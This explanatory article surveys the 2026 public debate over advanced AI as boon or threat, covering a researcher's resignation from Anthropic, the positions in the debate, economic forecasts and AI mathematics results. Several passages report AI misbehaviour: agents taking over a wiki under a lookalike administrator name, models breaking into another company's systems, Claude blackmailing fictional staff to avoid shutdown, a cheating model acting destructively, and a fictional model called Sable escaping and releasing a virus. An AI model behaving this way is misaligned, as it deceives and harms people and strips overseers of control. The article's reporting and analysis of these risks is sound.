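# Is Advanced AI a Boon or a Threat to Humanity? The Public Debate and the Race with China

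## What do people disagree about when they call AI a boon or a threat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a mind could do, such as writing, programming or interpreting a medical scan. The argument over whether it is a boon or a threat to humanity is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, the successors to the general-purpose models behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some of the people who build and study such models expect these future systems to cure diseases and make the world far richer, some expect a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and others expect neither. Researchers had this argument largely among themselves for decades, until a resignation in September 2026 brought it to a mass audience.

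Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. In his thread, much of which Hindustan Times reproduced in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but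 did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned.

Both men put limits on the claim. Hubinger wrote in the same post that he thinks the risk from present models is low. Coxon told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do is break into computer systems and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He described his colleagues' beliefs and made a forecast, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a cover-up. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relayed an interview in which he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew.

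Some readers suspected the forecast was a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That seems less likely in Coxon's case, because he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, and in November, after public ridicule, he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. Neither Anthropic's share sale nor Coxon's stock is evidence for or against the forecast itself.

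### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that train them. The label moves: a frontier model of 2023 is an also-ran in 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary enough that two people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived while agreeing on every test result. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It does not exist. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, a different usage altogether.)

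In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason not to rely too heavily on these thresholds. He wrote, in a passage that CBS News quoted, that an AI need only surpass enough human abilities to become "very useful or very dangerous", even if it remains worse than people at others. On his view, the benefits and dangers could arrive well before anyone agrees that AGI is here.

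Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* defines alignment as making AI systems behave according to human intentions rather than pursue unintended goals. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, described an example in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. At one point they edited under an imitation of the administrator's username, with one Latin letter swapped for a near-identical Cyrillic one. Moody objected to calling such agents "rogue" because the word attributes a human character to software and hides more important issues. The objection is fair, and "misalignment" is the better word partly because it doesn't require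 a theory of what the software wants.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. A misaligned agent that engineers can still halt and retrain is a fault, perhaps an expensive one, but not a loss of control. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so the term also covers outcomes in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. A catastrophe can also happen without misalignment, for example if a perfectly obedient model helps someone design a biological weapon.

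P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These figures are less comparable than they look. Axios collected several in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has given 10% to 20% for human extinction, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Extinction is much narrower than a very bad outcome, and Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit that Amodei's lacks. There are also no past superintelligences from which to compute a rate. Axios noted that people in a laboratory may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger told that an aircraft had a 10% chance of crashing would refuse to board. Both reactions are reasonable, because even a number that expresses ignorance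 is a reason for care if the person giving it knows the technology better than almost anyone.

### Four questions inside one

A person who calls AI a boon or a threat is answering four questions at once: how capable AI will become and how soon, how large its benefits will be, how likely a catastrophe is, and what should be done. People can agree on any one of these and still disagree on another.

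People disagree first about how capable AI will become and how soon, and much of the rest of the debate depends on this. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a few years away. Coxon's fear is based on an even faster process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. In November 2026 he told the news agency AFP that this could compress decades of AI research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, as The Standard reported in *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Anyone who thinks these dates are thirty years too early will consider most of the remaining debate premature.

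People disagree more about what limits AI's benefits than about whether those benefits exist. Advanced AI would help enormously in curing a disease if the main obstacle were a shortage of good ideas, but much less if it were the years a clinical trial takes. People also disagree about who would receive the gains, which forecasts of AI's capabilities can't settle.

The likelihood of catastrophe depends on which catastrophe is meant. Someone may worry mainly that people will misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks and think loss of control far-fetched, or the reverse. The remedies also differ, since restricting who may use a model helps against misuse but does little about a system that its own developer cannot control.

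People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do, as the events of that September week showed. Coxon believed superintelligence might kill everyone, and quit. Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. On the day Hubinger posted, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined that company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". The three men have similar fears but appear to differ over what someone can achieve from inside an AI company. Coxon described the reasoning at Anthropic as a belief that no one else will act responsibly, so the company must build the technology itself. If that belief is true, a careful company that withdraws leaves only careless ones developing the technology. Coxon called accepting the race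 "a hubristic gamble" and hoped for coordination instead. In the thread that Hindustan Times reproduced, he wrote that recent AI-driven attacks had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The same person can therefore expect both great benefit and great danger from AI, as Amodei and his co-founders do. "Anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good," they wrote to prospective shareholders in October 2026, in a letter quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They named leaps in curing diseases among the benefits, and in the same filing they warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei had said much the same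 for years, which is stronger evidence of his beliefs than a stock-market filing, where companies customarily list every risk their lawyers can think of. Even Coxon, two months after he resigned, called AI "a useful technology". Both expectations depend on how capable AI becomes, since a system able to do decades of research in months could do it for vaccines or for pathogens. Amodei's deepest disagreement may then be with people who doubt that such a system is coming at all.

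### Five positions

Accelerationists hold that AI should be developed as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths that faster development would have prevented. The Trump administration adopted a similar policy because of rivalry with China. "Whoever wins AI wins", the president said in September 2026, as Business Today reported. A month earlier, his adviser David Sacks had mocked Amodei's proposals for regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) responded in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* by pointing to industries that thrive under safety rules.

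Builders who want safeguards expect AI to transform the world, think it could go terribly wrong, and believe careful developers should lead its development. Amodei is the clearest example. In mid-September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed his call for a slower pace.

Another group wants to stop AI development, at least beyond some point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. Others set different limits. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors.

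Some people see AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects may be very large but will arrive over decades, at the pace of institutional change, and that people will have time to respond.

People who put present harms first, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, point to discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, lost work and the concentration of power in a few firms. They see talk of extinction as a distraction, convenient for companies that would rather discuss a hypothetical future than answer for what their products do now.

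People in this debate sometimes change sides. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) divided the industry into an Nvidia camp and an Anthropic camp, and contrasted Amodei's gloom with the optimism of Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Thirteen months later, Altman sided with Amodei, while Huang said no slowdown would happen.

### How the argument got here

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good saw both a boon and a threat in this. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention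 people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expanded on the proviso in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Such worries helped to create the companies that now alarm people. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity, and in 2021 some of its staff, unhappy with its direction, left to found Anthropic as a more safety-minded firm.

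Two public appeals followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and eventually more than 30,000 others. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined futures and ignored harms already taking place. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched xAI within months.

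The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released that May, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. None of them had signed the letter, which demanded that they stop work. The statement was easier to sign because it named a danger without proposing a remedy.

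On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company on behalf of the non-profit and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. More than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and within five days Altman was back under a mostly new board. Many saw the dismissal as a fight between safety and speed. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review it concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Whatever the motive, the crisis exposed a weakness in OpenAI's governance, because the directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out once staff and investors opposed the decision.

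Insiders had issued warnings before Coxon, but to smaller audiences. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made nearly the same complaint as Coxon's and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. By the time Coxon posted, American opinion had turned against data centres and their effect on electricity bills, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also pointed to an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size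 of Coxon's audience is no reason to trust his forecast more than Leike's or Sharma's.

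## How could advanced AI bring very large benefits?

The optimistic case starts from the same forecast that frightens Coxon. Training one human biologist takes about 25 years. A model that could do the same work would be expensive to train, but after training it once, its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. Skilled thinking would become cheap, and research held back by a lack of good ideas would speed up until something else limited it.

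Once AI can produce promising ideas quickly, what limits progress next depends on the field. Drug developers need trials in people, and a company with a better reactor design still needs a site, a licence and builders. Materials science offers an early example. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. The model had made candidates easy to generate, but chemists still had to work out which were any good, partly through laboratory tests.

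### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed version of this argument by an AI developer. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. The essay covers only what would happen in the five to ten years after its arrival.

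In biology, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in those five to ten years. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that a large supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, copies of an AI could pursue many of them at the same time.

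Amodei calls the result a "compressed 21st century", in which medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years.

He also accepts that several limits will slow progress. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is, and laws, habits and governments change slowly. Because of these limits, he is "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in one year. He expects AI to find ways around some of them over time, for example by developing better laboratory models of disease that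 make long animal experiments unnecessary.

He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and measuring a small effect takes a very large study. Regulators can approve a drug that works really well much sooner, as they did when they approved the COVID vaccines in nine months.

That part of the argument seems too optimistic. COVID trials finished quickly partly because the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers fell ill within months for researchers to compare the vaccinated with the rest. The first CRISPR medicine took much longer. It works very well, but British regulators approved it in November 2023, eleven years after scientists showed that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen point. AI might have shortened the design work, but doctors would still have had to wait to see how patients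 fared. Drugs against ageing would take the longest to test, unless researchers find a measurable sign in the body that reliably tracks ageing, which Amodei himself says is probably the most important thing missing. His point about late discoveries also suffers from hindsight, because a connection looks obvious once somebody has made it.

Amodei is less confident about everything outside the laboratory. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world "a dream scenario" that would take deliberate effort by companies and governments. He sees no strong reason to believe AI will favour democracy or peace.

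### The economic and moral claims of accelerationism

Andreessen's manifesto relies on the same mechanism, but he concedes far less. It combines a claim about what makes societies rich with a claim about what people owe one another, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the second.

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He believes that free markets turn technology into abundance and that AI can be applied to almost any problem. Jones (2023) highlighted Andreessen's ambition for a human population of 50 billion or more that goes on to settle other planets. Andreessen also cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they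 create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

Most economists would accept that long-run growth depends on technology, but they would be more reluctant to accept the belief VentureBeat attributes to the manifesto, that technological progress powered by free markets "will invariably lead to society's betterment". Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when new machines needed workers to run them and competitors could copy most inventions. It may not hold for a technology that replaces those workers, especially if only a few companies can afford to build it.

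Andreessen calls the deaths that a slowdown would cause "a form of murder". That follows only if AI would prevent those deaths, building it quickly would not cause more deaths than it prevents, and failing to develop a cure is as bad as killing. Andreessen mostly asserts these premises rather than arguing for them, and he lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, objected that Andreessen presents his politics as something else.

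Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Two pseudonymous writers produced its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), and Forbes later identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that are better at capturing and using energy, and they count life, intelligence and markets among those forms. They conclude that people should help this process along, and they profess no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

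The e/acc argument has almost nothing to do with curing diseases. Someone could accept every optimistic growth forecast and still reject the argument, because something isn't good just because nature tends towards it. A universe full of busy machines and no people would satisfy the e/acc principle, but most people would call it a catastrophe. Many who use the e/acc label mean only that they like technology and dislike regulation, so the label alone doesn't reliably show whether someone holds the view in the founding text.

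### What AI has done in mathematics

The best evidence so far that AI can produce important new ideas comes from mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the run of results began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. By late November, AI companies or their staff had claimed results on three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

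The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof that smooth motion under these equations can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released a written paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

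On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean code do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result probably stands, though readers of the paper may be studying the wrong argument. Credit is also disputed. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

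On the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the statements in the code matched the original problems. That check is necessary because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

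The day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. It also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that many corrections normal for mathematics at the frontier. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some to contain serious mistakes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish its failures. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 published groups amount to roughly 9%, although OpenAI left out solutions it thought too minor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

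The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about a function whose zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note.

Outsiders certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, published the next day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. An error would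 have to get past all of these checkers to go undetected, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

Nobody, including Alpöge, properly understands the proof yet. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that he chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps in areas where he is not an expert, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of them "might make zero sense". On the same day, he and Buckmaster claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that no one outside their team had checked that claim.

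These achievements surprised some experts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. It is less clear how much they will benefit anyone outside mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that the same ability could speed up medicine and engineering, which rely on mathematics. But mathematicians had already assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and many had built further results on that assumption.

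In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match their experiments.

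Mathematics is also the science least affected by the limits Amodei lists. A model can try thousands of arguments in a day and have them checked almost immediately, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to be recruited. AI's success in mathematics is strong evidence that it can produce ideas of the highest quality, but much weaker evidence about how long a cancer drug would take to develop.

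### Biology and software

In biology, Amodei points to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. He calls it a proof of principle, but "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Judging a broader claim of discovery requires knowing how much the model contributed. If a model identified a new enzyme after biologists had told it their unpublished findings, the result could still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that AI could run the whole research process, as the virtual biologist in Amodei's essay does.

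Even in software, where programmers adopted AI early and the work needs no laboratory, faster coding may not give users much more finished software. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review one another's changes, test the product and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. Measuring how much code AI writes can therefore greatly overstate what users gain from it.

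### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth disagree by a factor of hundreds. One of the lowest forecasts comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use it for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14% on each task, productivity would rise by roughly 0.66% over the decade. He left out scientific breakthroughs, which he thought unlikely to have much effect within that time.

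Acemoglu's result depends heavily on the inputs. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his figure.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster than today, or around 30% a year. An economy can build more factories as it gets richer, but it cannot quickly produce more human workers. If AI could do nearly all human work, the economy could expand its workforce by making more chips and robots. Their output could pay for still more chips and robots, and the growing AI workforce could also find ideas that made the rest of the economy more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such growth was plausible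 if AI can broadly replace human labour, but said that high confidence was not yet warranted.

How much AI could raise output depends heavily on the share of tasks it can do. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *s* of them for free. If workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). With Acemoglu's 4.6%, even a flawless AI could add at most about 5%. Output could double at 50%, grow tenfold at 90% and grow a hundredfold at 99%. At 100% the formula sets no ceiling, but energy, land, raw materials and other constraints would still limit output.

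The same arithmetic applies within a single industry. Suppose coding is 40% of the work that goes into a software release. A tool that made coding three times as fast would increase the number of releases by about 36%, and even instant coding would increase it by only about 67%. This is a rough illustration, since teams can reorganise their work around a new tool.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the general argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), concluding that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential yet hard to improve. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever has not been automated, and progress there limits overall growth. People can often use more of a cheap good in place of an expensive one, which allows more growth than if goods had to be used in fixed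 proportions. But the gain may be small where there is no good substitute, as with a clinical trial.

Part of Acemoglu's estimate is out of date, because he based his 20% figure on what he judged language models could do around the time of GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 can do far more. His caution about how much of that ability firms will turn into output is harder to dismiss, because writing code or designing a drug is only one step towards a finished product. The high estimates require AI to take over almost all tasks, including those in nursing, construction and laboratory work, and they depend more on automating the last 10% of tasks than on automating the first 90%. Those last tasks are likely to be mostly physical or legal, and skill at proving theorems helps least with that kind of work.

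## How could advanced AI endanger humanity as a whole?

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI describe four ways it could happen. AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended could take control from people. Someone could use an obedient system to kill enormous numbers of people, most plausibly with a biological weapon. People could gradually lose their influence as AI replaced them in the economy and the state. Or a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it permanently.

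### The argument for a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally. Soares called the death of every human being the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Their case has four premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people, including at strategy, persuasion and scientific research.
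2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers want.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and if nobody can switch the system off.
4. People may get no second try, because a system that has escaped their control can stop them from correcting the mistake.

Those who see AI as a normal technology, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, reject the argument's claim that AI will far surpass people. The rest of the argument is about what would happen if they are wrong.

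The claim about training comes from how developers make a modern model. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A model trained to please its users might likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with pleasing them during training. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in their book that engineers can't inspect such a system's plans, and that its goals may change again once it can rewrite itself.

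Stuart Russell illustrates Bostrom's point about shutdown with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though it has no fear of death.

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to take over, and have to hope that what they learn also applies to the first system that is strong enough to do so.

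In a fictional example from the book, a company sets a model called Sable to work on unsolved mathematics. Sable copies itself out of the company's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually has a virus released that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Russell told the news agency AFP that a system might instead use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack into early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. He compared asking people exactly how a superintelligence would kill them to asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out.

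Not everyone is convinced that AI could endanger humanity, because software has to act in the physical world before it can kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building a virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replied that a lethal design is only the beginning, because the work fails if the temperature, timing or order of the steps is wrong. If slow experiments hold back AI's medicines, they should hold back its weapons too, although somebody making a weapon can skip the safety trials. Slow experiments would probably delay a hostile system more than stop it, and a delay helps only if people notice what is happening.

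### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, denies that a more intelligent system would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because status helped their social primate ancestors survive and reproduce. AI has no such ancestors, so they expected it to have this drive only if somebody built it in.

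That argument answers the fear of a villainous machine better than it answers Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In an online debate the same year, LeCun told Russell that the robot's reason to stay switched on disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The remaining question is whether developers can install those safeguards reliably. LeCun thinks they can, at least in a different kind of AI from today's language models, where designers would specify the objectives and limits directly. His objection therefore also requires rejecting the claim that training can't reliably set goals, and it is much less reassuring about the models companies are building now.

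In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also denies that AI will inevitably seek power, but for a different reason. He thinks pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model pursues a single narrow goal with relentless logic, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they are first trained on. Later training seems mostly to select among these characters.

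Amodei's own worry is based on the strange, unintended behaviour that developers keep finding in AI models, and doesn't depend on a general tendency to seek power. Some of this behaviour will be persistent and some destructive, and a powerful enough system that combined the two could threaten everyone. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals. LeCun's objection has little force here, because Amodei doesn't assume that intelligence leads to ambition. But Amodei's conclusion is also weaker. He considers misalignment a real risk, but rejects the view that theory alone makes it even probable.

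Bengio is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on the danger, but he thinks developers could avoid it by building a different kind of system. International Business Times reported that he worries most about agency, meaning systems that can act as well as answer questions. He and several colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it would be less useful to customers who want work done for them, which is why companies keep building agents.

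Some critics doubt that people would have only one chance. They often suggest that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as rival people and countries do. Amodei replies that companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may all fail in similar ways, and that even a few misaligned copies could do great damage where attack is easier than defence. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation is still controllable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further and put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, The Tribune's *TechTonic* reported. That date is less than four years away, so someone could agree with him and still accept all four premises.

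Modest disagreements about the premises can produce very different estimates of the risk. Someone who considers each of the four premises 90% likely, given the ones before it, gets about a 66% chance that all four hold (0.9⁴). Someone who gives each premise 50% gets about 6%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this calculation more carefully, with six premises, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He first put the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Multiplying can understate the risk, because a catastrophe might happen in a way the premises leave out. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he admitted that nobody knows how to estimate it.

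### What AI agents did in 2026

Some evidence about training comes from laboratory experiments. In one that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics say that such experiments entrap a model by giving it a story in which misbehaviour is the obvious next step. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments, a model that had learned to cheat despite instructions not to went on to behave destructively in other ways.

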